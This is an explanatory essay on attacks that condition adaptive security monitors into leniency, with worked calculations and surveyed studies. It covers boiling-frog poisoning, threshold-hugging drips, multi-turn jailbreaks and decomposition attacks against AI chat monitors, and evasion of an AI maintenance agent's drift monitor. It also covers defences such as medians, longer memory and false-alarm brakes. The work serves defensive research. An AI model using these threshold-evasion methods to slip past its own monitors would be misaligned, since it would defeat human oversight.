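# Can attackers exploit safety systems that relax after periods of calm?

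## How defences come to relax, and what that offers an attacker

Many security systems adjust their own strictness. A bank's fraud system lets through the payments a customer usually makes, a network monitor re-estimates typical traffic every night, and an auditor who has found nothing wrong for a year opens fewer files. Each is an adaptive defence, meaning a safety or security system that changes its strictness, or what it counts as normal, based on recent observations. Honest users benefit, since a system that never adjusted would keep blocking the same harmless payments.

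A patient attacker may also be able to exploit this adjustment. A conditioning attack is behaviour meant to make an adaptive defence more lenient before the real attack. The provisional answer, tested here against eight kinds of system from factory monitors to AI agents, is that such attacks can work in practice where the attacker can shape the evidence on which the defence relaxes. This is a problem for defenders because an attacker can easily produce evidence of calm, often by doing nothing.

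### Why a defence relaxes at all

Most detectors give each event a score and raise an alarm, or block the event, when the score passes a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of harmless events that also pass it. Suppose a company's computers log a million events a day, ten of them real attacks, and its detector catches all ten. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector also flags about 1,000 harmless events, so roughly one alarm in a hundred is real. At 0.01%, it flags about 100 harmless events, and one alarm in eleven is real. If somebody spends five minutes on each alarm, checking them all takes 84 hours of work a day at the first rate and about nine at the second.

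Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same argument for a small site with 100,000 events and two intrusions a day. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Even at a rate of one in 100,000, a detector that missed nothing would be right about two times in three. On this account, the false positive rate limits how useful a detector can be. Staff also adapt to false alarms. Axelsson cites research on control rooms in power stations and paper mills to suggest that most operators would lose faith in a device long before half its alarms were false. The paper also repeats a piece of security lore from 1948, which is to attack an alarm system during working hours because guards used to false alarms react slowly.

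*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that acting on every alarm is expensive because so many are false, while acting on none makes the detector useless. An operator can raise the threshold for everybody, but the detector then misses more attacks. Adapting to each account's history seems better. A payment of £4,000 is suspicious from a student's account but routine from a builder's merchant's, and a system that knows the history of both accounts can flag the first and pass the second. This reduces false alarms without relaxing the checks on unfamiliar accounts, but it makes the system dependent on the history.

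Normal behaviour also changes over time. A detector compares new events against a baseline, its picture of normal behaviour, and a fixed baseline goes stale. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, point out that network traffic varies with the time of day, and that a computer's internal activity depends on which programs are running. Detectors therefore need regular retraining, in the extreme case after every data point. Usually no one verifies the new data before it enters the baseline, because companies buy detectors to avoid checking a million events a day by hand.

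### Four ways of relaxing, and the attack that fits each

A defence may relearn its baseline from recent activity. Suppose a monitor tracks how much data an office computer sends out each day and raises an alarm when a day's total is more than 20% above the baseline. Each night it sets a new baseline from 90% of the old one plus 10% of that day's total. An attacker in control of the computer tops up the traffic every day to exactly 20% above the baseline. The baseline then rises by 2% a day, roughly doubles in 35 days and passes ten times its starting level after 117. No day sets off the alarm, although the final day's volume would have done so on the first day. This is a boiling-frog attack, a conditioning attack that shifts what a defence treats as normal through many small steps, each of which the defence accepts. It is one kind of poisoning, which means feeding a learning system chosen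 data so that it learns something useful to the attacker. Axelsson long ago listed this as a weakness of self-learning detectors, which an attacker could teach to treat illegitimate activity as ordinary.

Many systems also let suspicion fade with time, so that someone who mistypes a password on Monday is not still suspect on Friday. A defence's memory window is how much of the past it still counts when it judges the present. In slow-drip probing, the attacker exploits the edge of that window by testing or using the defence at a rate low enough that suspicion fades as fast as it builds up. In an on-off attack (also called oscillation), the attacker alternates good and bad behaviour so that the record recovers between abuses. Engineers who design trust scores for networks of small wireless sensors know this problem well, because a sensor should be able to regain trust after a temporary fault.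 *Trust management for defending on-off attacks* (Chae, DiPippo and Sun, 2015) describes weaknesses in existing schemes for restoring trust and proposes one meant to tell temporary errors from disguised malice, even though the two can look identical.

Defences also relax for identities they have come to trust. A seller with 500 satisfied customers gets less scrutiny than one who signed up yesterday, and an attacker can earn the same treatment. Reputation farming means earning a good record, by honest or staged behaviour, in order to misuse it later. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) treats reputation as an asset that its owner can cash in, and mentions an attempted sale of a fake painting on eBay in which two of the fraudsters had built their ratings through honest sales and mutual praise. Whether farming is worthwhile depends partly on the identity cost, which is the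 money, time and effort needed to obtain one trusted account or identity. If that cost is close to zero, a bad record hardly matters, because its owner can simply open another account. If it is high, the attacker needs a final theft large enough to cover it.

Finally, a defence may keep its standards but apply them less often. For example, an inspector might read every document from a new supplier at first, but only one in twenty after a year without problems. An attacker can exploit this by behaving well until checks become less frequent, which is a form of reputation farming. If half of all documents are checked at random, ten forgeries have about one chance in a thousand of all getting through. If only 5% are checked, the same ten have about a 60% chance.

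Real systems combine these. A bank may relearn a customer's spending pattern, let an old warning expire and exempt long-standing customers from some checks, all based on the same twelve months of transactions. A patient attacker can then loosen several controls with one campaign.

### Where plain evasion ends

Many attacks beat a detector without changing it, as when a forger makes a better banknote and a machine accepts it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes attacks by stage. Poisoning happens while a model is in training, and evasion happens after deployment, when the attacker alters an input so that the finished model misjudges it. This distinction works well for a model whose training ends before deployment, but an adaptive defence keeps training while in use. An event that it judges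 today may be part of its training data tonight, so one input can serve as both evasion and poisoning.

A more practical test is to imagine resetting the defence to its state before the attacker arrived, then presenting only the final, harmful act. If the act still gets through, the attacker found an existing gap. If it now sets off the alarm, the attacker's earlier behaviour had conditioned the defence to let it through. Boiling-frog attacks and reputation farming are clearly conditioning attacks. Some conditioning attacks are not poisoning in NIST's sense, since a seller's rating can rise while the formula that calculates it stays the same.

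Slow-drip probing fits awkwardly among the conditioning attacks, because each drip would also pass a freshly reset defence. The attacker relies on leniency that comes with the passage of time and doesn't need to create any. Slow-drip probing still belongs with the conditioning attacks because it exploits the same weakness, a defence that discards its history, and because operators face the same choice about how much history to keep.

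AI chat systems have their own versions of these attacks. A jailbreak is an input or series of inputs that gets an AI model to give help it should refuse. A jailbreak in a single message is plain evasion, but one that uses a run of messages, each making the next seem a little more acceptable, starts to look like conditioning. A decomposition attack splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. It may leave the defence unchanged and succeed only because the defence checks each request separately.

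A stateful monitor, by contrast, judges an event together with earlier ones. A monitor without memory cannot detect a harm that arrives in pieces, so it makes more sense to address conditioning by changing how a monitor remembers than by removing its memory. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, compared the two kinds of detector on false sensor readings in physical plants and found that the one with a history had an advantage.

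### Two kinds of memory and what they miss

The simplest memory is a fading score:

S(t) = λS(t−1) + x(t)

Here x(t) is the suspicion added in period t, S(t) is the running score, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the previous period's score that carries over. Jøsang and Ismail use this recursion for ratings, with separate running scores for praise and complaints, reasoning that people change and old feedback may no longer describe them. If λ is 1, old suspicion never fades, and if it is 0, only the latest period counts. At λ = 0.9, suspicion loses half its weight in between six and seven periods, and the effective memory window is about ten periods.

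If the threshold is 5 and an attacker adds 0.49 every period, the score rises and then levels off at 0.49 / (1 − 0.9) = 4.9, where the tenth of the score that fades each period equals the 0.49 coming in. The alarm therefore never sounds. After 1,000 periods the attacker has added 490 units of suspicious activity, about a hundred times the amount that would trigger the alarm if added all at once.

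The second standard memory is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a running total of suspicion above an allowed rate, reset to zero when it would fall below zero:

G(t) = max(0, G(t−1) + x(t) − k)

The allowance k is the amount of suspicion per period that the operator is willing to attribute to ordinary noise. *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of university lecture slides, traces the method to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page and explains that it can reveal a shift too small to notice on any one day, because the excess accumulates. The fading score shrinks in proportion to its size, but the sum loses a fixed k every period, so an attacker who adds exactly k each period can keep it unchanged indefinitely.

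*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) works out the best attack on a cumulative sum for someone who knows its settings. The attacker raises the sum to the threshold in the first period, then adds k each period to keep it there. With k = 0.5 and a threshold of 5, the attacker adds 5.5 units in the first period and 0.5 in each one after, for a total of 505 units over 1,000 periods without setting off an alarm.

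If the rate is just above the silent rate, and both memories start at zero with a threshold of 5, the first alarm comes as follows.

| Suspicion added each period | Fading score, λ = 0.9 | Cumulative sum, k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | never | never |
| 0.51 | period 38 | period 501 |
| 1 | period 7 | period 11 |
| 5.1 | period 1 | period 2 |

The fading score is quicker in every row where an alarm sounds, but the comparison overstates its advantage because it is more prone to false alarms. An honest user whose ordinary activity adds 0.4 per period has a steady fading score of 4, and one odd day worth 1.5 is enough to cause a false alarm. The same user's cumulative sum stays at zero, and the same odd day raises it only to 1. An operator could therefore lower the cumulative sum's threshold considerably before honest users noticed. That would catch the 0.51 attacker far sooner, but it would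 not help against the 0.49 attacker.

Any score that forgets has a rate of incoming suspicion below which it never triggers an alarm. For the fading score, this rate is the threshold times (1 − λ), which is 0.5 in the example. For the cumulative sum it is k, and for a plain count over the last ten periods it is a tenth of the threshold. Only a score that forgets nothing has no such rate, and it brings back the false alarms. An honest user who picks up 0.01 of undeserved suspicion per period reaches a threshold of 5 after 500 periods, so every long-standing customer is eventually flagged. The operator can lower the rate towards the level of suspicion that honest users pick up by chance, but going below that level would flag honest users.

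A defence can also have the wrong kind of memory. Corll (2026) shows in *Peak + Accumulation* that a weighted average of suspicion scores across the turns of an AI conversation never rises above the score of the worst single turn. Twenty mildly suspicious turns therefore score the same as one.

Bursts are less efficient than a steady drip. If an on-off attacker faces the same fading score and strikes every ten periods, bringing the score up to 4.9 each time, each strike can add about 3.2 units once the pattern settles. That averages 0.32 units a period, compared with 0.49 for the steady drip. The on-off attacker accepts the lower total because some harms, such as a forged contract, can't be split into smaller pieces.

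These calculations favour the attacker. They assume the attacker knows λ, k and the threshold, and can control the suspicion added to two decimal places. In the table, the fading score catches an attacker who misjudges slightly and adds 0.51 per period in period 38, after about 19 units of harm. But a cautious attacker can add only 0.3 per period and still do harm equal to sixty times the threshold in 1,000 periods. The more important assumption is that harm grows in proportion to suspicion. That is roughly true of stolen data, but not of an attack that needs everything to happen within an hour. A thousand periods is about six weeks if the system updates hourly. If it updates daily, it is nearly three years, which is longer than many thieves will wait.

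The usual measure of a detector, its detection rate, also can't distinguish good detectors from bad ones when the attacker adapts. Urbina and colleagues observe that if the attacker always stays just under the threshold, the detection rate is 0% wherever the operator sets it. They instead measure how much damage an undetected attacker can do per unit of time against the expected time between false alarms. By this measure, a detector that never catches the attacker can still be useful because it forces the attack to go slowly.

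How much room an attacker has therefore depends on the system. The same questions apply to each one: what relaxes, who supplies the evidence for relaxing it, how long the attack takes, what the attacker gains, and what, if anything, stopped the attack.

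## Network and industrial monitors that relearn what is normal

The monitor in the office example followed a single number, so an attacker could easily raise the level it treated as normal. Networks and industrial plants produce many readings that move together, so an attacker who changes one also disturbs its relation to the others. An early experiment suggested that this made plant monitors very hard to poison, but a larger one found them vulnerable too, at least to an attacker who knew the detector well.

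### A backbone network that retrains every week

Denial-of-service attacks flood a target with traffic until it stops working. A monitor can measure the total traffic on every link of a network, but a flood along one flow, from one entry point to another, is easy to miss in a busy link's total. Abilene, a research network in the United States, had 12 entry points in 2004 and therefore 144 possible flows.

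Principal component analysis makes unusual readings easier to spot by finding the few patterns that account for most of the variation in many measurements. Suppose a network has two links, and the second usually carries half as much traffic as the first. If the readings are plotted with one link on each axis, a week of them forms a long, thin cloud around a sloping line. The direction of that line is the first principal component. The detector splits each new reading into a part along the line and a remainder at right angles to it. A busy afternoon leaves almost no remainder, because traffic rises on both links in the usual proportion. The detector can therefore pick out a flood on the second link alone, which moves the reading off the line and leaves a large remainder.

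The Abilene data have 54 link measurements instead of two, and four components capture most of their variation. The detector squares the remainder on each link, adds the squares and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. The operator picks a tolerable false positive rate, and a formula sets the threshold so that harmless traffic should exceed it only that often. The formula uses the remainders in the training data and assumes they follow a bell curve.

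The detector usually retrains every week, so one week's traffic supplies the components for judging the next week's. Before each retraining, the system discards every time slot it flagged as abnormal. This gives limited protection against poisoning because the filter is the same detector that the attacker is trying to corrupt, and anything it misses this week becomes part of next week's baseline.

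In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied an attacker who controls one entry point and plans a flood along one flow. During the training week, the attacker sends harmless junk traffic, or chaff, along that flow. The amount has to vary because the components depend on variation, and a constant addition would only raise the average. Enough uneven chaff tilts the components towards that flow. The later flood then lies mostly along a direction that counts as normal, so its remainder stays small.

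The researchers trained the detector on one week of recorded Abilene traffic and tested it on the next, choosing the two weeks on which the clean detector performed best. They simulated a flood on each of the 144 flows in each of the test week's 2,016 five-minute slots. They also tested slower attacks, in which the chaff grows from week to week. The table gives the main results.

| Attack | Added traffic on the affected links | Preparation | Floods missed |
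|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | none | none | 3.67% |
| Attacker knows the traffic on one link | 10% | 1 week | 28% |
| Attacker knows all traffic, including future traffic | 10% | 1 week | 38% |
| Boiling-frog attack, slower | 5% more each week | 3 weeks | 50% |
| Boiling-frog attack, faster | 15% more each week | 3 weeks | over 70% |

The attacker in the third row is unrealistic, and the researchers included it to find the limits of the method. Even with that attacker's knowledge, the best plan is to add chaff only along the flow that will carry the flood. The attacker in the second row needs to watch only one link, and adds chaff when that link is already busy. The 28% chance of success is an average over single five-minute slots, so someone who kept trying would get a flood through on the third or fourth attempt on average, although the failed attempts would set off alarms.

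An earlier abstract by the same team, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008), reported slightly lower figures. Adding 10% more traffic raised the miss rate from 4% to 24%, and adding 4% was enough to double it. The team also found that using more principal components did not help. Changing the threshold does not fix a poisoned detector either. In the 2009 tests with 20% added traffic, the detector's scores separated floods from harmless traffic little better than chance, so a stricter threshold would mostly produce more false alarms.

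The boiling-frog attacks went largely unnoticed. When the traffic grew by 1%, 2% or 5% a week, the detector rejected only about 5% of the chaff. At 15% a week, it rejected much more at first, but after a month of poisoning it rejected no more than in the slower attacks.

The slow attack ends up adding almost as much traffic as a one-week attack. Three weekly rises of 5% leave the links carrying about 16% more than at the start, while a one-week attacker needs to add about 18% to reach the same 50% miss rate. The slow attacker's advantage is that traffic changes little from one week to the next, and the detector compares each week only with the one before.

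The slow results also rest on weaker evidence. The one-week tests used real traffic, but Abilene's traffic changed so much over the six months of recordings that the detector worked inconsistently from week to week. For the longer tests, the researchers therefore generated artificial weeks of traffic with a stable pattern. Stable traffic should be the easiest case for this detector, so its failure there is a bad sign. But the three-week figures may not carry over to a real network, where natural changes could hide the chaff or undo its effect.

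### Replacing averages with medians

ANTIDOTE is also the name of the defence that Rubinstein and colleagues built. Ordinary principal component analysis measures variation by the standard deviation, which a few extreme values can dominate. The readings 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 have a standard deviation of about 1.6, but if an attacker changes the 12 to 60, it rises to about 22.6. ANTIDOTE uses the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the readings from their own median. It is 1 both before and after the change.

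ANTIDOTE looks for directions in which this sturdier measure is large. No efficient exact method exists, so it tries a grid of directions and refines the best one. It also replaces the alarm threshold, because the remainders have more extreme values than a bell curve would produce. The new threshold comes from a distribution with heavier tails, which is also fitted using medians. Both changes are necessary, because the old formula badly underestimated the spread of the new remainders and would have set the threshold too low.

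In one illustration with 35% poisoning, the ordinary component shifted towards the attacked flow and the robust one moved noticeably less. Across the tests, ANTIDOTE missed fewer floods than the original detector, rejected more of the chaff before retraining and protected nearly all of the 144 flows. Its advantage grew with the amount of poison. On clean traffic, it missed attacks and raised false alarms at almost the same rates as the original.

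Medians resist a minority of extreme readings, which is what an attacker produces by adding most of the chaff in the busiest slots. But if the attacker can shift more than half of the readings a little, the median shifts too.

### Water plants and a simulated chemical plant

An industrial plant's detector should be harder to poison than a bank's, because physical laws link the plant's sensor readings. If water flows into a tank and none flows out, the level must rise. An attacker who fakes only the level sensor must get the detector to accept a level that contradicts the flow meter. A bank has no such law to check against when a customer's payments slowly grow.

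In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tested this idea on an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a series of readings into fewer numbers and then reconstructs the readings from them. After training on normal operation, it reconstructs normal readings well and unusual ones badly, and a large enough error sets off the alarm. The researchers regularly retrained it on new readings, leaving out any that had raised an alarm.

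The attacker knew the detector's design, settings and retraining schedule. But the plant's controller and the detector received the same faked readings, so the attacker could not deceive the controller while sending the detector normal-looking ones. An attempt counted as a success only if neither the poisoned readings nor the final attack raised an alarm, and the retrained detector produced no new false alarms on clean data.

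The researchers generated poisoned readings in two ways. The simpler method moves from normal readings towards the planned attack in the largest steps that stay below the threshold. The other works backwards through the training process to calculate how each poisoned reading would change the network, then adjusts the readings accordingly. On artificial wave signals, both methods could hide moderate attacks, but hiding the largest took more poisoned samples than there were clean ones in the training set. When the detector worked on short overlapping stretches of the signal, as industrial detectors usually do, neither method could hide a significant attack that pushed the signal above its usual peak.

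The main test used recordings from SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore. Kravchik and Shabtai chose ten attacks that faked sensor readings, for example by reporting a low water level so that a tank would overflow. They could not hide any of the ten at full size. After they shrank the attacks, in one case to about a third of its original size, four went undetected. One of these needed no poisoning because the smaller attack already fell below the detection threshold, and a stricter threshold stopped it. In the other three, the detector modelled only two readings, and adding two related ones blocked the poisoning completely.

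Kravchik and Shabtai attribute this resistance to two causes. The readings are physically linked, so it is hard to fake some without contradicting others. The network was also small, with few adjustable numbers, so changing them to accept the attack tended to worsen its predictions on clean data. The overlapping stretches make the attack harder still, because each faked reading appears in several of them and has to fit them all.

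The extended study, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, contradicted this conclusion. It used seven of the SWaT attacks, all on water-level sensors. The simpler method hid all seven when the detector examined two time steps at once, and six when it examined 10, 20 or 30. Hiding an attack took between one and 39 poisoned samples. Poisoning also worked on recordings from a water distribution testbed and on data from a simulated water network. On artificial signals, an attacker with unlimited time could get the detector to accept almost any target.

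Three of the seven attacks faked the level in the first tank, two of them with an abrupt jump. A detector that modelled the tank's level, inflow, valve and pump blocked those two in a 2020 study, but one that modelled the same four readings accepted both in a 2022 study. With the simpler method, this took at most 35 samples. The two studies scaled the readings and built the attack data differently, so the comparison does not show which change mattered. Either way, the earlier resistance depended on the details of the test, not just on the physics.

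Recorded data doesn't show how a real plant would respond to an attack. When a sensor reports too much flow, a controller closes a valve, other readings change, and the detector may notice those changes. Kravchik and colleagues therefore tried four attacks on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant. Each was meant to force a shutdown after the faked readings had ended. All four succeeded, after four to eleven poisoned samples. In three, the alarms disappeared. In the fourth, they fell from 349 to 71, and the remaining ones came just before the shutdown, too late to be useful.

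But the attack took a lot of preparation. The poison itself could shut the plant down too early, so the researchers trained one model to predict how the other readings would respond and another to predict shutdowns. For the shutdown model, they used between 518 and 19,537 simulated cases per attack. A real intruder would need a faithful copy of the plant to do the same. The attacker also had to know the detector. When the researchers used poison designed for an autoencoder on a different type of network, all 70 attempts failed, although the poison did reduce the errors that the second network registered.

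The number of samples is a poor measure of how long an attack would take, which depends on how often the plant retrains. If each sample needs its own weekly round of retraining, the chemical plant attacks would take between one and three months, and the longest SWaT attack about nine months. Over such periods, normal changes in the plant may undo the poisoning, and an operator has more time to notice it.

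Some of the remedies have few drawbacks. On the SWaT data, the operator could lower the threshold from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms, and lowering it only to 0.1 made many attacks fail or require more poisoned samples. Using longer stretches of readings also made poisoning harder, and lowered a standard measure of detection accuracy by only 2–4%. Running two detectors side by side, one with short stretches and one with long, made poisoning harder still. For one artificial attack, poisoning either detector alone took five to eight samples, but poisoning both took 62.

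### Limiting the speed of drift

A monitor can limit how fast readings change instead of checking whether they fit together. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) does this for an AI agent that schedules engine maintenance. A separate model uses sensor readings to predict how many operating cycles an engine has left, and the agent orders work based on that prediction. An attacker who tampers with the sensors can make a healthy engine look worn out or a failing one look healthy.

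Engines do not repair themselves, so the remaining life should never rise, and it should fall by at most one cycle per cycle of use. An engine with 100 cycles left should have 95 left five cycles later. ConfGuard takes the last 30 predictions it accepted, subtracts the cycles used since each one was made, and uses the median of the results as its reference. If a new prediction differs from the reference by more than a set tolerance, ConfGuard sends the case to a person and keeps the rejected prediction out of the history.

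The tolerance is wide because it has to allow for the prediction model's errors. By the paper's figures, an attacker who controls the whole history can lower the prediction by about 21 cycles per reading. A healthy engine starts at 125, the model's maximum, so an attacker could trigger a needless maintenance order in as few as four readings. In practice the median of 30 predictions should move more slowly, since the attacker has to replace about half of them to move it a full step.

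The main tests used 100 simulated jet engines and compared ConfGuard with a fixed range, which accepts any prediction that is physically possible for that type of engine. Attackers who made no effort to hide set off ConfGuard's alarm on every engine before causing harm. A covert attacker with a single attempt could trigger needless maintenance in 52.9% of healthy readings under the fixed range and 4.6% under ConfGuard. A covert attacker who replanned at every reading and kept each step within the limit succeeded in 100% of healthy readings under the fixed range and 63.8% under ConfGuard. ConfGuard did not detect this attacker before harm on any engine.

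Part of the rise from 4.6% to 63.8% is due to conditioning. Every accepted step enters the history and shifts the reference, so the monitor later accepts predictions it would have rejected at the start. The rest comes from differences between the tests. The persistent attacker had more freedom to move the prediction, and success rose from 52.9% to 100% even under the fixed range, which doesn't change with history. Arunkumar and colleagues describe the persistent attacker as an upper limit, because it can place the prediction anywhere tampering could take it. Real attackers would probably do worse.

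These successes are also the less serious kind, since the researchers put the cost of needless maintenance at $200 and that of a missed engine failure at $50,000. A persistent covert attacker could make a failing engine look healthy in 22.1% of cases, whether the system used ConfGuard, the fixed range or no monitor, so the speed limit gave no protection against this more dangerous attack. The prediction model itself limited the attack, because tampering could typically raise a prediction by only 9 cycles but could lower it by 67.

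A longer memory helps, since the persistent attacker succeeded 86.8% of the time when ConfGuard kept only five predictions. A tighter tolerance helps less and costs more. With the five-prediction memory, raising the target share of clean readings sent to a person from 5% to 20% cut the attacker's success rate to 77.5%, but it raised the cost of handling false alarms from $1.33 to $7.44 per decision. A speed limit of this kind guarantees only that the drift takes at least a certain time. For a simpler detector, Kloft and Laskov proved the stronger result that the attacker's total gain is capped under certain outside constraints.

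When suspicious cases go to a person, an attacker can also cause disruption by setting off the alarm on purpose. In the tests, this sent 96.1% of decisions to staff. Such an attack is easy to notice, but the agent does almost no useful work while it lasts.

The more promising fix is to stop the attacker from influencing the history the monitor learns from. When Arunkumar and colleagues updated the reference only at inspections, held every 25 cycles, the persistent attacker's success rate fell from 63.8% to 48.0%. With this schedule, 2.7% of clean readings went to a person, so the gain did not come from extra false alarms. With inspections every 50 cycles, the success rate was 65.5%, slightly worse than with no inspections. By then the reference no longer matched the engine, and the monitor had to accept a wider range of predictions.

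## A detector with proven limits on how far it can be shifted

Kloft and Laskov calculated how fast and how far poisoning can move one simple kind of detector. An attacker who supplies all the incoming data can move it without limit, but one who supplies only a small share can't move it far on average, even if the attack never ends.

The detector treats each event as a point in space. A web request, for example, becomes a list of numbers describing its contents, so similar requests lie close together. The detector averages n past points to find their centre, or centroid. It accepts any new point within a fixed radius r of the centre as normal and flags the rest. To keep up with change, it updates the centre after every point it accepts, but never includes flagged points in the average. Engineers have used such detectors on network traffic, wireless sensors and jet engine vibration.

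The attacker wants the detector to accept a harmful point that lies outside the ball. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the centre, the radius r and the update rule, and can add new points but not alter old ones. They measure progress by the displacement D, the distance the centre has moved towards the target divided by r. If the target is three radii from the original centre, the attacker needs D = 2, because the edge of the ball reaches the target once the centre has moved two radii.

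Each accepted point moves the centre towards itself, and a more distant point moves it farther. But the detector rejects any point outside the ball, and a point off the direct line to the target moves the centre partly sideways. The attacker's best choice is therefore always a point on that line, just inside the ball's edge. The edge moves with the centre, so the next point can be slightly farther out.

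### How far the centre can move

Suppose the detector starts with n honest points and remembers everything. The first attack point is one of n + 1 points, so it moves the centre by 1/(n + 1) of a radius. The second moves it by 1/(n + 2), and so on. After i attack points:

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

Solving for i gives i ≥ n(e^D − 1), so the attacker's effort grows exponentially with the distance. *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) traces the first analysis of this detector to Nelson's work in 2005 and a 2006 paper by Nelson and Joseph. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) gives the same bound and explains that the attacker's early points add weight to the average, which makes it harder to move later.

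Retraining in batches also limits how fast an attacker can shift the detector. The detector only accepts points within one radius of its old centre, so each batch moves the centre by less than one radius, however many points the attacker sends. Shifting it by two radii (D = 2) therefore takes at least three batches, or three weeks if the detector retrains weekly.

The accumulated data that limits an attacker's influence also slows the detector's response to legitimate changes in traffic. Once a detector has averaged a million requests, another thousand hardly affect it. Operators therefore usually limit the average to a window of n points.

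In the simplest version, each new point moves the centre by 1/n of the distance between them. The attacker's point is always one radius away, so every point adds exactly 1/n to the displacement:

D = i/n

The attacker's effort now grows only in proportion to distance, because early points no longer slow down later ones. The backbone network detector also had a short memory, since it learned each week's baseline from the week before.

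Choosing more carefully which old point to discard doesn't solve the problem. Dropping a random point gives the same result on average. Dropping the oldest is worse at first, because each attack point at the edge of the ball replaces an honest point from the middle. With a window of 1,000, the attacker would reach D = 2 after about 1,160 points instead of 2,000.

A more promising rule drops the stored point most similar to the new one, which should preserve variety. Kloft and Laskov simulated this with 100 stored points and 500 attack points. The displacement still grew linearly, and it grew faster when each point consisted of more numbers. The rule did about as well as full memory when each point had only a few numbers, but worse than the simplest version when each had many.

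So far, the attacker has supplied every new point. Now suppose that each new point comes from the attacker with probability ν and is otherwise honest. Honest points are scattered around the original centre, so on average they pull the displaced centre back. An attack point moves the centre forward by 1/n, and an honest one moves it back by D/n on average. The expected change per new point is therefore:

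(ν − (1 − ν)D) / n

This is zero when D = ν/(1 − ν), and the expected displacement never exceeds that value, however long the attack lasts. At ν = 5%, the limit is 0.053. With a window of 1,000, the centre moves halfway to the limit after about 730 new points, fewer than 40 of them from the attacker. Continuing the attack after that gains the attacker very little.

The table compares the three cases for a detector that starts with 1,000 points. The two middle columns assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. The last column assumes that honest data keep arriving, and gives the share of the new data that the attacker must exceed to reach the target on average.

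| Target's distance from the centre | D needed | Attack points, full memory | Attack points, fixed window | Share to exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 radii | 0.1 | about 105 | 100 | 9% |
| 2 radii | 1 | about 1,720 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 3 radii | 2 | about 6,390 | 2,000 | 67% |
| 5 radii | 4 | about 53,600 | 4,000 | 80% |

The share in the last column is the fraction of the distance from the center to the target that lies outside the ball, so a target three radii away requires two thirds of the data. For a target just outside the edge, the required share is small, and full memory is hardly better than a fixed window.

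The limit applies to the average outcome, and chance can push the centre beyond it. Kloft and Laskov also bound the variance, which shrinks as the window grows. For a window of 1,000 and an attacker's share of 5%, the long-run standard deviation is at most about 0.024, nearly half the limit. An attacker who can see the centre could wait until chance pushes it unusually far, then attack. For a window of 100,000, the standard deviation is at most about 0.002. In a simulation with that window, the centre closely followed the predicted curve over 500,000 points.

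### Stopping when honest users get blocked

The calculation for an attacker who supplies a limited share of the data assumes that the detector accepts every honest point. But as the ball moves, it leaves some honest points behind, and once the detector rejects them they no longer pull the centre back. An attacker who supplies 30% of the data faces a limit of 0.43. If the detector starts rejecting half of the honest points, the attacker's share of the accepted data rises to 46% and the limit doubles to 0.86. The ball can then move farther, which leaves even more honest points outside it.

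Kloft and Laskov use this side effect as a warning sign. The operator tracks the false positive rate, and if it passes a chosen level α, the detector stops learning and reloads an earlier state known to be safe. With this false-alarm brake, the expected displacement is at most:

(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

When an attacker controls 5% of the data, a brake set at α = 0.5% gives a limit of 0.058, slightly above the limit of 0.053 when the detector accepts all honest data. At α = 2.5%, the limit is 0.080.

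The brake is useful because moving the ball far enough blocks honest users, which is hard for the attacker to hide even if nobody has noticed the poisoned data. But the brake works well only if the ball fits the honest data closely. If all honest points lie within half the ball's radius of its centre, the ball can move by half a radius before the detector rejects any of them.

The operator also has to know which alarms are false. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding back new data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false positive rate, and only then letting the detector learn from it. Their experiments measured the rate on 500 requests known to be harmless, where 0.5% amounts to two or three requests. An operator without such a sample has to check alarms by hand or treat every alarm as false. Treating every alarm as false would let an attacker stop the learning at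 will by sending junk, and Kloft and Laskov don't analyze that kind of attack.

Barreno and colleagues proposed a complementary check, which they had not tested. After each retraining, the operator runs a set of known intrusions through the detector. If the detector accepts an unusual number of them, someone may have poisoned it. The check could reveal an attack before any honest user notices a problem, but it would work less well for a new intrusion unlike any in the set.

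### A test on real web traffic

To test the theory, Kloft and Laskov recorded ten days of web traffic at a German research institute and drew a random sample of 2,950 requests from the 145,069 recorded. For the harmful points, they used 69 attack instances in 20 classes. Each class was based on a real exploit, which is input that makes a vulnerable program run an attacker's code. They described each request by the three-byte sequences it contained.

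The first test gave the attacker full control of the new data. The detector stored 250 requests, discarded the stored request most similar to each new one, and started with a false positive rate of 0.1%. To get an exploit accepted, the attacker had to overwrite 2% to 35% of the stored requests, or roughly 5 to 88.

The attack progressed at about half the speed that theory predicts for the simplest fixed window. One reason is that the ideal attack point may not match any real request, so the researchers had to approximate it by combining pieces of genuine ones. The combined requests can be unusually long, which might attract attention. Despite this slower progress, the attack needed few requests because the exploits were already close to the edge of the ball.

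Kloft and Laskov then calculated the share of traffic an attacker would need for each class if honest requests kept arriving. This time the detector learned from 1,000 requests. The exploits lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii beyond the edge, and the shares needed ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. Fifteen of the 20 classes required more than 13%, and the other five required less than 10%.

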